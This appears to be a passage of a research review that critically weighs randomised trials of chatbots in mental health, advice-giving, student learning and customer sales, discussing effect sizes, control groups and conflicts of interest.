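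Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a more striking figure, an average 51% reduction in symptoms among users with depression. But this compares the same users before and after, and people often seek help when they feel at their worst and then improve somewhat anyway. This may be why people on the waiting list improved more than two-fifths as much as those who used the chatbot, Therabot.

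Dartmouth also quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, as saying the results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial can't establish this because it had no group that saw a therapist. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau call for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length, and for an active control. They also report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Because the trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff, an unsupervised one might do worse.

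### Better than nothing, but better than a workbook?

People on a waiting list may put off seeking other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon, and chatbot users may rate their symptoms more favorably because they know they are getting help. Several reviews have pooled trial results, but their findings depend on which trials they include and what the comparison groups received.

The largest of these reviews, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generate their own replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students. In the table, a positive effect favours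 the chatbot.

| Chatbots and comparison | Trials or comparisons | Outcome | Effect (SD) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots | 14 | Mental health problems | 0.30 | 0.004 to 0.59 |
| CBT chatbots | 10 | Depression | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| CBT chatbots | 8 | Anxiety | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
| Students, against little or no help | 3 | Depression | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Students, against little or no help | 4 | Anxiety | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
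| Students, against another conversation | 2 | Depression | −0.17 | −0.91 to 0.58 |

The estimate for generative chatbots comes from 6,314 people, but its uncertainty range almost includes zero. The effects also varied greatly between trials. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67 SD, which spans serious harm to very large benefit. They registered the review's plan only while revising the paper, so readers can't check whether they chose their methods before seeing the results.

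Part of the variation comes from combining very different uses of chatbots. One of the 14 trials measured the anxiety of students who practised spoken English with a chatbot. In another, ChatGPT helped doctors answer questions from patients about to have knee surgery. An average across such trials is a poor guide to what a therapy chatbot does for someone with depression.

Zhang and colleagues also found larger effects for chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support than for those that helped with a task. These chatbots were tested in different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain the result. People's emotional health was also no better after a month with relationship-seeking models than after a month with colder ones.

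The reviews agree quite well on depression but not on anxiety. The student review's main analysis counted only comparisons with little or no help, which would make chatbots look more effective, but this should have raised its estimate for depression too. With so few trials, the result can depend on which ones a review includes. Many student trials are also weak. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* (Nyakhar and Wang, 2025) found that eight of nine studies reported an improvement, but it rated only two as good, and up to 61% of participants dropped out.

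Two newer trials used stricter comparisons. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, some had Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation with an LLM, and the rest had a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression symptoms fell about equally in both groups.

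The company that makes Limbic Care ran this trial and had predicted that the app would relieve symptoms more, so it had no reason to understate a benefit. The result suggests that the conversation mainly keeps people using the material, and that either the lessons help or people were improving anyway. App users who chose its guided therapy sessions reported a larger fall in anxiety, but they may already have been more motivated.

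Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared an LLM built for therapy with ordinary ChatGPT. They told 44 people to complete nine sessions with the therapy chatbot over three weeks and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Another 43 got neither chatbot. Compared with that group, depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 0.47 SD with the therapy chatbot and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot reliably improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

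The trial found no sign that the specialised design helped, though it was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots. Fewer people finished all nine sessions with the therapy chatbot (39%) than with ChatGPT (62%).

### Preventing distress in students

Self-help can aim to prevent illness as well as treat symptoms. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app meant to strengthen people's well-being before they become ill. "Proactive" in the title therefore means preventive, not that the chatbot starts the conversation.

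Flourish is an app built around an LLM chatbot called Sunnie. Users record an emotion and talk to Sunnie about it, and Sunnie suggests a short activity, such as writing in a journal, walking in nature or complimenting someone. The app rewards users with badges and sums up their moods in a weekly report. Many of the activities are meant to bring users closer to other people rather than to the chatbot.

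In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the Flourish app or a waiting list for six weeks. They asked the Flourish group to use the app at least twice a week, and students used it on an average of 3.5 days a week. Everyone filled in questionnaires at the start and then every two weeks.

By week six, students with Flourish reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list. The difference was 0.33 SD, give or take about 0.2 SD, up from 0.23 SD at week four. It came from small changes in both groups, and neither group's overall score for positive emotion changed reliably over the six weeks. For instance, feelings of calm rose among Flourish users, while another kind of positive feeling declined only among students on the waiting list.

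Flourish users also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. These results only just reached statistical significance, and the trial tested about a dozen outcomes, so one or two of them could be due to chance. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

Cachia and colleagues point out that the students were not a clinical sample and used the app for only about 5–20 minutes a week. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, and if the app prevents depression, six weeks may be too short to show it. Given these limits, the trial supports the claim that students with the app felt somewhat better than students waiting for it, but not that Flourish prevents mental illness.

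Even this trial has two weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the app with a waiting list can't separate the effect of its content from the effects of receiving attention or wanting to give the expected answers. The two lead authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third author advises it and owns shares. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the authors who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest. These precautions make it harder to bias the results, but they don't resolve the problem with the waiting-list comparison.

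### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

Most people who turn to a chatbot with a personal problem probably use a general-purpose one that has no therapy programme. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied this with 2,302 UK adults in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

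After one conversation, 75.6% of people in the groups that discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the group that discussed hobbies. GPT-4o had given the hobby group suggestions too, although its only instruction was to keep the conversation on their hobbies. Discussing a personal problem raised the share who reported following advice by 16 percentage points.

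Even those 16 points don't measure how much the advice changed what people did. The two groups received different advice, and trying a new recipe is not the same as asking a manager for fewer hours. The personal conversations also contained more advice, which gave people more chances to follow some of it. Some participants would have done what the chatbot suggested anyway, since someone who complains of poor sleep, for example, may already have decided to drink less coffee.

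A better test would have the LLM write advice for every participant but show it to only half, chosen at random. Researchers could then ask both halves whether they had done what it recommended. If the advice was to cut down on coffee, and 60% of those who saw it did so compared with 50% of those who didn't see it, the advice would have changed the behaviour of about one person in ten.

Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about minor ones. Over 60% reported following the advice even when an LLM grader had rated the stakes as high. The researchers suggest that users rely on chatbots without considering the possible consequences. But relying on chatbots this way is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and it rarely was. The researchers judged 0.09% of the model's replies potentially harmful, and a filter replaced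 those before anyone saw them. The study doesn't show whether people would also have followed bad advice.

Following the advice did not lead to lasting improvements in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and social life into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower (by 0.09) than those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers think the hobby conversations temporarily improved well-being. At follow-up the gap was 0.02, which could be chance, and well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level.

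Participants who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being. But this was just as true in the hobby group, so there is no sign that solving a personal problem caused the improvement. People who are ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better. Others may give the answers they think the researchers want.

About 6–8% of participants moved from below to above the screening threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up. The rate was much the same among people who discussed their problems as in the control group, who discussed their hobbies, so it would be hasty to blame the chatbot. However, a study of a single conversation can't show whether heavy use of companion chatbots is harmful. The study also did not recruit people who were already ill.

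### What personal information adds

Luettgau and colleagues also varied how GPT-4o gave advice. Some versions had stronger safety instructions, some had instructions to give concrete suggestions, and some received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. Only the personal information reliably changed the share of people who said they had followed the advice, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points.

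Personalisation more likely made the suggestions suit people's circumstances better than made them more numerous, because the model gave about as many without the personal information. People who received personalised advice also had slightly higher well-being at follow-up (by 0.05) than those who received general advice, but no higher than the hobby group.

A user who returns every day gives a chatbot much more information to use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to an LLM about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the LLM received no background information about them, another received a summary of a long survey they had completed beforehand, and a third received summaries of their earlier conversations.

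After the first session, people using either personalised version were less willing to take the model's advice than people using the ordinary one, by 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the survey version. Willingness then rose in all three groups, by about 0.08 points a session with the ordinary version and faster with the survey version. At those rates, the gap between the survey and ordinary versions would have halved to about 0.19 points by the fifth day. Repeated use also made people feel closer to the model and rate it as more competent and useful, whether or not it was personalised.

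Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before they have got to know it. This can't fully explain the first day's results, because the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on. But it had the same instructions to personalise its replies as the survey version, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the results. Replies that are meant to sound personal but aren't based on any information about the user could easily put people off.

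The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues asked how willing people were to take advice they had just received, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later whether people had followed it. Someone may dislike a suggestion that is tailored too closely to them and still act on it later. The models and their instructions also differed, so neither result can be generalised to all personalised chatbots.

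After five days of chatbot advice, people who used the ordinary or memory version had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the survey version did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the decline might have had another cause, such as thinking about difficult relationships every day. The researchers also did not record whether anyone stopped confiding in friends.

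### Feeling, reporting and doing

What people say is often as good as any other evidence of how they feel. No device can record hopelessness, for example, so a depression questionnaire must include a question about it.

Researchers could often record what people do instead of relying on self-reports, which can differ from behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people who used the version with memory did not report opening up more than the others, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster over the five days. They may not have noticed how much more they were revealing. The study also recorded how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted in a final task, and personalisation made no reliable difference.

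Researchers can also observe an action that tells them little about a person's life. Limbic's software recorded a large increase in how much people used the app, but the purpose of a self-help app is to help people feel better, and someone can complete every exercise about worry and still lie awake at night.

It is harder, but possible, to check whether people follow advice about ordinary life. Clinic records show whether someone booked a check-up that a chatbot suggested, and a wearable device can estimate whether they went to bed earlier. If a chatbot advised someone to apologise to their sister, researchers could, with permission, ask the sister whether they did.

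## What do chatbots change in how students study and learn?

Chatbots that text students about deadlines get a few more students to enrol and earn good grades, but there is little sign that the texts change how they study. AI tutors have raised test scores in some trials and lowered grades in another. Some of the best results come from classes where a teacher planned how students would use the tutor. Most students rarely ask the tutor for help when doing so is optional.

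### Getting students to enrol and hand in work

Every year, many Americans accept a college place but never start, some because they miss a deadline or give up on the paperwork. Researchers call this "summer melt". In 2016 Georgia State University in Atlanta tried to reduce it with Pounce, a chatbot that texted admitted students from April to August. The university linked Pounce to its own records, so students got reminders only about tasks they had not finished, such as applying for financial aid or sending a school transcript. When students texted questions, Pounce replied from a bank of prepared answers and forwarded the ones it couldn't answer to admissions staff. Staff replies went into the bank, which grew from about 250 answers to more than a thousand.

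Researchers randomly assigned 7,489 admitted students to get Pounce's messages or only the university's usual communications. The messages raised enrolment by 3.3 percentage points among students who had already committed to Georgia State. Summer melt, the share of committed students who don't enrol, fell by 21%, which implies a drop from about 16% to 12%. The messages had essentially no effect on students who had not committed, many of whom probably meant to go elsewhere. As with petitions and vaccines, the prompts mainly helped people who were already willing.

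A second trial extended the texts to students who had already started at Georgia State. By the end of the academic year, students who got the texts were about three percentage points more likely to have applied for financial aid and registered for the autumn. The university then gave the chatbot to everyone.

However, a later 4,442-student trial of a similar chatbot found no statistically significant effect on enrolment across the whole sample (WWC, 2021). The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), a US government service that reviews education research, accepted the trial's design without reservations. The researchers found a three-point rise among students who would be the first in their family to attend college, but this is weaker evidence than an overall effect because a trial with several subgroups is likely to show a gain in one of them by chance.

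In a paper summarised by Georgia Tech, Page, Meyer and colleagues (2025) suggest that such texts should work best when they come from a sender students trust and expect to hear from, fit the student's circumstances, and concern a required, well-defined task. Completing a financial aid form meets the last condition, but passing a course meets it less well because it takes months of varied work.

Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Chat*, tested whether texts could help with that too. Between 2021 and 2023 they randomised 2,483 students in two large online courses at Georgia State, American government and microeconomics. Half got two or three texts a week from a chatbot that did not use an LLM. On Mondays it listed the week's tasks and adjusted the message for students with missing work. Other texts offered encouragement or reminded students about an exam they had not taken. The comparison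 group still got the instructors' usual emails, so the trial measured what the chatbot added.

The chatbot raised the share of students earning an A or a B by four percentage points, from 61%. It had no reliable effect on the average numerical grade or on the overall share who withdrew or got a D or an F. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by seven points out of 100, while men's did not change. Meyer and colleagues tested many subgroups and found no such difference in the government course, so the microeconomics result needs to be replicated.

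Grades can rise without students learning more. In microeconomics, practice quizzes counted for 15% of the final grade, and students with the chatbot completed more of them. Their average practice mark rose by 3.6 points, worth about half a point on the final grade (3.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.5). More students in both courses also attended tutoring sessions, but this explained only a small part of the improvement.

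Grades in the students' other courses did not change. If the texts had taught students to manage their time, those grades should have risen too. Meyer and colleagues conclude that students followed the specific advice in the texts but did not apply it elsewhere.

### Tutors that respond to boredom and confusion

Tutoring chatbots are designed to intervene while a student is working. AutoTutor, developed by Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis, taught subjects such as computer literacy by asking questions and discussing the student's answers. Sidney D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues then built Affective AutoTutor, which also responded to the student's boredom, confusion and frustration.

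The program estimated a student's emotional state from the course of the dialogue, facial features recorded by a camera, and posture measured by pressure sensors in the chair. When it detected a negative emotion, it changed its wording, its tone of voice and its on-screen character's expression. It might tell a frustrated student that the material was difficult and encourage them to keep going, then return to the lesson.

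D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues compared the emotional version of AutoTutor with the original. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotional version, mainly in the second of two sessions, but students who knew more did not benefit. Perhaps encouragement helps only people who have run into difficulty, and the others would rather get on with the material. The experiment was small and found a gain in only one subgroup, but it measured learning, which few studies of warm chatbots have done.

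It is unclear whether an LLM tutor would have the same effect. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, mention newer chatbots that try to identify and react to users' emotions. They suggest that users may benefit, but they base this on mixed findings from research with human coaches. In one study they cite, clients' satisfaction with the coaching relationship did not predict whether the coaching succeeded. None of the 2026 tutor trials discussed below varied how the tutor responded to feelings. Repeating the original experiment in European schools would face legal limits on emotion recognition.

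### Better with the chatbot, worse without it

A chatbot can help a student finish an exercise without teaching them how to do the next one. Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11. They made two tutors from the same LLM, GPT-4, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer to a maths problem. The researchers instructed "GPT Tutor" to help students find the answer themselves. A third group of students had no AI tutor.

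Students using GPT Base scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without a tutor, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without a tutor, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that students who could get answers from GPT Base did less of the thinking that practice is meant to require. Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but showed no measurable gain on the exam. Performance with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of learning, even when the chatbot withholds answers.

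Restricting students' access to a chatbot does not always help them learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good performance. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own, and some could use it at any time. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first.

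This conflicts with the Turkish result less than it seems to, because Fischer and colleagues restricted when students could ask for help, while Bastani and colleagues restricted what kind of help they got. University students working towards a reward may also take more care than schoolchildren to use a tutor to understand the material.

### Three tutor trials from 2026

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested LLM tutors in ordinary courses, and their results range from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

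The gain comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that asks questions instead of simply giving solutions. Teachers used it in half their lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up the main points. They also wrote questions to start the conversations.

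Students in classes that used Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher on a final mathematics test, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google had an interest in a good result, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Only 5% of the conversations focused on getting direct answers.

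Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In each school they randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy, a website with maths lessons and exercises, during daily sessions for students who had fallen behind. The site includes Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

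The programme, which combined Khan Academy exercises with the AI tutor Khanmigo, raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low doubt that Khanmigo contributed much, because the gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This figure is useful for schools that can keep students in the programme, but it doesn't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. It is also too high if students kept some of the benefit after leaving the sessions.

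The third trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large public university in the United States. Within the same course, students in classes with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in classes without it. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, just short of statistical significance. Students who were the first in their family to attend college appeared to lose more than others.

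Participation on the university's online learning platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities without improving their performance. This explanation fits both results, but platform activity is an imperfect measure of effort because some students may have moved their studying to the tutor. Final grades are also less uniform than scores on a common test because they can depend on how each instructor marks.

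*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another trial by one of these researchers, which found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle school students. This makes it unlikely that the researchers' method is simply biased against AI tutors.

### Most students rarely ask for help

Students in Tennessee had the Khanmigo tutor one click away in sessions they had to attend, but most didn't use it most of the time. Almost all (96%) messaged it at least once. But in the second year, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

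Many of the students' messages to Khanmigo involved little thought. Bare answers to the tutor's questions made up 39%, and clicks on suggested prompts another 24%. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The design partly explains the bare answers, since students will often reply with just a number when the tutor asks for one. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

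In January 2026 Khan Academy began opening its tutor's chat window automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. An open window is a weaker prompt than a message about a mistake the student has just made, so this does not fully test a tutor that messages students first.

Younger children used a reading tutor even less. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children given time to use an AI literacy platform independently never did. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adults who sat with children and encouraged them raised use by one to four minutes a week, but Oreopoulos and Low report that this did not raise achievement.

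Requiring students to use the tutor may help somewhat more. In a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues varied whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*). The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a test a week later were small and uncertain. The most promising results came when students also had to keep practising until they got three answers right in a row.

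### Use, supervision or design?

A fourth trial helps to explain why the other three disagree. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked university instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or at least a term later. The tools included tutors for exam practice, coaches that questioned students about their reasoning and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59.

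| Trial | Students | How the AI fitted into the course | Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Junior secondary, Sierra Leone | Teachers planned lessons around it | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle school, Tennessee | Students could ask it for help during exercises | Mathematics test, per school year | +0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues | One US university | Students had access to a tutor linked to the course | Final grade, same-course comparison | −0.37 |
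| Li and colleagues | 19 universities | Instructors designed tools for their own classes | Supervised exams | +0.32 |

Chance could account for some of the disagreement. The results from Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ by 0.20 SD, which is within the margin of error of about 0.24 SD. But chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the gains in Sierra Leone and the losses found by Liu and colleagues.

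The Gemini classes and the second year in Tennessee differed more in how students spent their time than in how much they spent. Students averaged about 15 hours with the chatbot in the Gemini classes and about 11 hours on Khan Academy in Tennessee, but the Tennessee students spent most of those hours on exercises without consulting the tutor. Low use also can't explain the fall in grades at Liu and colleagues' university, because a tutor that students ignored should have had no effect.

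Supervision alone is not enough. Adults were present in both Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In the reading trials, they got children to use the platform a little more, but the children's reading did not improve.

A tutor that withholds answers isn't enough either. Gemini's Guided Learning, Khanmigo and GPT Tutor all withhold answers, and the gains ranged from about zero to 0.26 SD. The Turkish experiment suggests that withholding answers can prevent harm, but students also have to make good use of the hints.

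The design of the lesson is a better explanation. In Sierra Leone, the teacher assigned a conversation with the chatbot and the class discussed it afterwards, whereas in Tennessee the task was to finish exercises and the conversation was optional. Li and colleagues also attribute their result to instructors, who knew their students and could adjust the tools during the term.

Their trial doesn't prove this, however. It compared classes that had the new tools with classes still waiting for theirs, adjusting for each class's past results, but it didn't test an off-the-shelf tutor. The instructors had also agreed to take part and received technical support, so other instructors might benefit less from AI. To isolate the value of lesson design, researchers would have to give the same tutor to every class and randomly assign only some teachers to build lessons around it.

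The tutor's effect also depends on what students would have without it. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier educational software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while many students in the Tennessee comparison group already had practice software. This may explain part of the difference between those two trials' results, but it doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found a large gain at well-resourced universities.

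The quality of the AI's teaching seems to be less of a limit. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The AI planned and taught a lesson based on each student's mistakes, so students did not have to decide when to ask for help.

### Who gains

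Stronger students may benefit most from AI tutors. In Sierra Leone, the tutor's effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in a student's starting score. This implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average, but only 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below. Google suspects that weaker students gain less because they are less motivated, weaker at reading and less familiar with computers.

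Affective AutoTutor showed the opposite pattern, helping students who knew little. It looked for signs of difficulty and responded without waiting for a question, whereas students who text with an LLM usually have to put their confusion into words. This might explain the contrast, but Affective AutoTutor is much older than Gemini and differs from it in many other ways.

Students' opinions of an AI tutor are a poor guide to whether it works. In Li and colleagues' survey, 16 times as many students said the AI had improved their course as said it had made it worse, yet neither ratings in the universities' own course evaluations nor recorded engagement rose. Exam scores rose, so in this case the students learned more without appearing to study harder or enjoying the course more.

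## What do chatbots change in how customers behave?

Shoppers who can ask a chatbot questions buy more often than shoppers who are told that nobody is available to help. At one large retailer, a chatbot sold about as much as human staff. Results are more mixed when a company wants customers to do something they would rather not do, such as repay a late loan.

Companies routinely record purchases, returns, repayments and complaints, so observed behaviour is easier to study in customer service than in health. They can also randomly assign customers to different versions of a service, sometimes millions at a time. But companies choose which experiments to run and which data to release. A sale serves the company but not always the customer, so a good test also checks what happens after the purchase. Some of the best-known research on how a service chatbot should behave measures satisfaction,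 intentions or a click in a simulated chat, rather than using sales records.

### Answering questions before a sale

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer that sells internationally. One, in September and October 2023, tested an AI chatbot that answered questions about products, prices and delivery in many languages. The experiment covered 44,614 customers who had contacted the retailer before buying. Some got the chatbot, and the rest got the retailer's usual response, an automatic message saying customer service was unavailable. The retailer's human agents mainly handled problems after a sale.

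In other comparisons, some customers talked to human agents, and others talked to the chatbot first and then to a human if the chatbot couldn't resolve their question.

| Service | Compared with | Sales per customer | Share of customers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No service | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Chatbot | Human agents | +3.7% (could be chance) | −1.0% (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, then human agents | No service | +25.0% | +29.0% |
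| Chatbot, then human agents | Human agents | +11.5% (borderline) | +4.8% (could be chance) |

The 16.3% gain comes from comparing answers from a chatbot with no answers at all. The same data imply that human agents raised sales by about 12% over no service, so most of the gain probably came from having any help. Compared directly with human agents, the chatbot's true effect on sales could be anywhere from about 6% lower to 14% higher, so it may have been somewhat better or worse than the staff, but not drastically worse.

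The automatic message may have put some customers off, which would inflate the 16.3%. Fang and colleagues respond by pointing to the comparisons with human agents. Those comparisons show that the chatbot performed comparably to human agents, but they don't measure how many sales were lost because of the message. The researchers also see strong benefits from combining the chatbot with human agents. But the combined service outsold the chatbot alone by only about 15 cents per customer, with a margin of error of roughly 20 cents, so chance could explain the difference.

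Sales rose because more customers bought something, about 73 in 1,000 with the chatbot compared with 60 in 1,000 without any service. Those who bought spent about 4.5% less each with the chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance. One plausible reason is that people who contact a shop before buying often have a question about one product. Someone who learns that a charger fits British sockets may buy it, but has no new reason to buy a second.

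The spending result is harder to interpret than the result for the number of buyers, because it excludes everyone who bought nothing. If the chatbot persuaded hesitant customers to buy cheap items, average spending per buyer could fall even if the chatbot also persuaded others to spend more.

### Information or persuasion?

The chatbot may have sold more because it told customers what they needed to know, or because its polished replies made the products more appealing. Fang and colleagues can't separate these explanations because the chatbot supplied information and sales talk together, and the retailer withheld the conversations for confidentiality reasons. A better test would compare two chatbots that give the same facts, only one of which also promotes the product.

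Customers' later behavior is some evidence that the chatbot did not mislead them. They were not detectably more likely to return their purchases within a year, and the share of ratings with four or five stars was 4.5% higher, though that result was borderline. Still, people may keep a disappointing purchase because returning it is too much trouble, and only some customers leave ratings.

Across the retailer's AI tools, sales rose most among customers who had bought little there before. They had the most to learn, which fits the explanation that the tools raised sales by providing useful information. But these customers may also have been easier to persuade.

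The experiment was too short to show whether the chatbot created new demand or only led people to buy sooner. It also can't show whether customers bought less from other shops. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others had consulted for it, although the large sample and random assignment make the main result hard to dismiss.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a bot

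Before LLMs became common, Luo, Tong and colleagues tested whether it matters that customers know a seller is a machine (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019). They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, an INFORMS press release about the experiment.

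When the chatbot did not say it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start cut the purchase rate by about 80%. For example, a chatbot that sold to ten customers in a hundred without disclosure would sell to about two with it.

The calls were highly structured, so differences in the chatbot's performance are unlikely to explain the loss. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when disclosure came late in the call, but customers then had less time to consider it.

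Disclosure also did less damage among customers who had used AI before, so the effect may be weaker now that chatbots are familiar. By contrast, in the LLM experiments on opinions, believing the other party was an AI either made people easier to persuade or made no difference.

These results may be compatible with the sales experiment. The participants had agreed to a discussion and had no money at stake, whereas the customers received an unsolicited call and had to decide whether to buy. A direct retest would have an LLM make the same kind of sales call, with and without disclosure.

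### Human-like cues and small requests

Salespeople and charities often use the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which they make a small request before a larger one. People who agree to the first request may agree to the second to stay consistent. Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the technique with a simulated banking chatbot built on IBM's Watson Assistant, which predates current LLMs.

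Participants asked the chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. It then asked them to answer a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire. Some participants first got a smaller request, to rate the chatbot from one to five stars. The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The more human version called itself Alex, said "I", asked how people were and responded to their answers.

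| Chatbot | Agreed without a small request first | Agreed after a small request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

In a study by Adam and colleagues, the share of people who agreed rose from 63% to 84% when the chatbot was human-like, making them about a third more likely to agree. The paper describes them as almost four times as likely, but that figure compares the odds, meaning the number who agreed divided by the number who refused.

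The evidence for the small request is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers excluded 22 people who had refused it. They wanted to test the technique on people who had accepted the first step, but the exclusion left the most cooperative people in those groups. Without it, there would have been about 175 participants. If half of them got the small request, about a quarter of that half refused it. If all of these people had also refused the questionnaire, agreement would have been about 64% with the small request and 74% without it. A company that used the technique might therefore gain nothing overall.

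Removing these people does not explain the effect of the human-like cues, because that effect appeared with and without the small request. However, the experiment can't show which cue mattered. The human-like chatbot's request was also more personal, because it asked for feedback to improve itself. In both versions, people agreed by clicking "Yes". The chat then ended, and nobody had to complete the questionnaire the chatbot had described.

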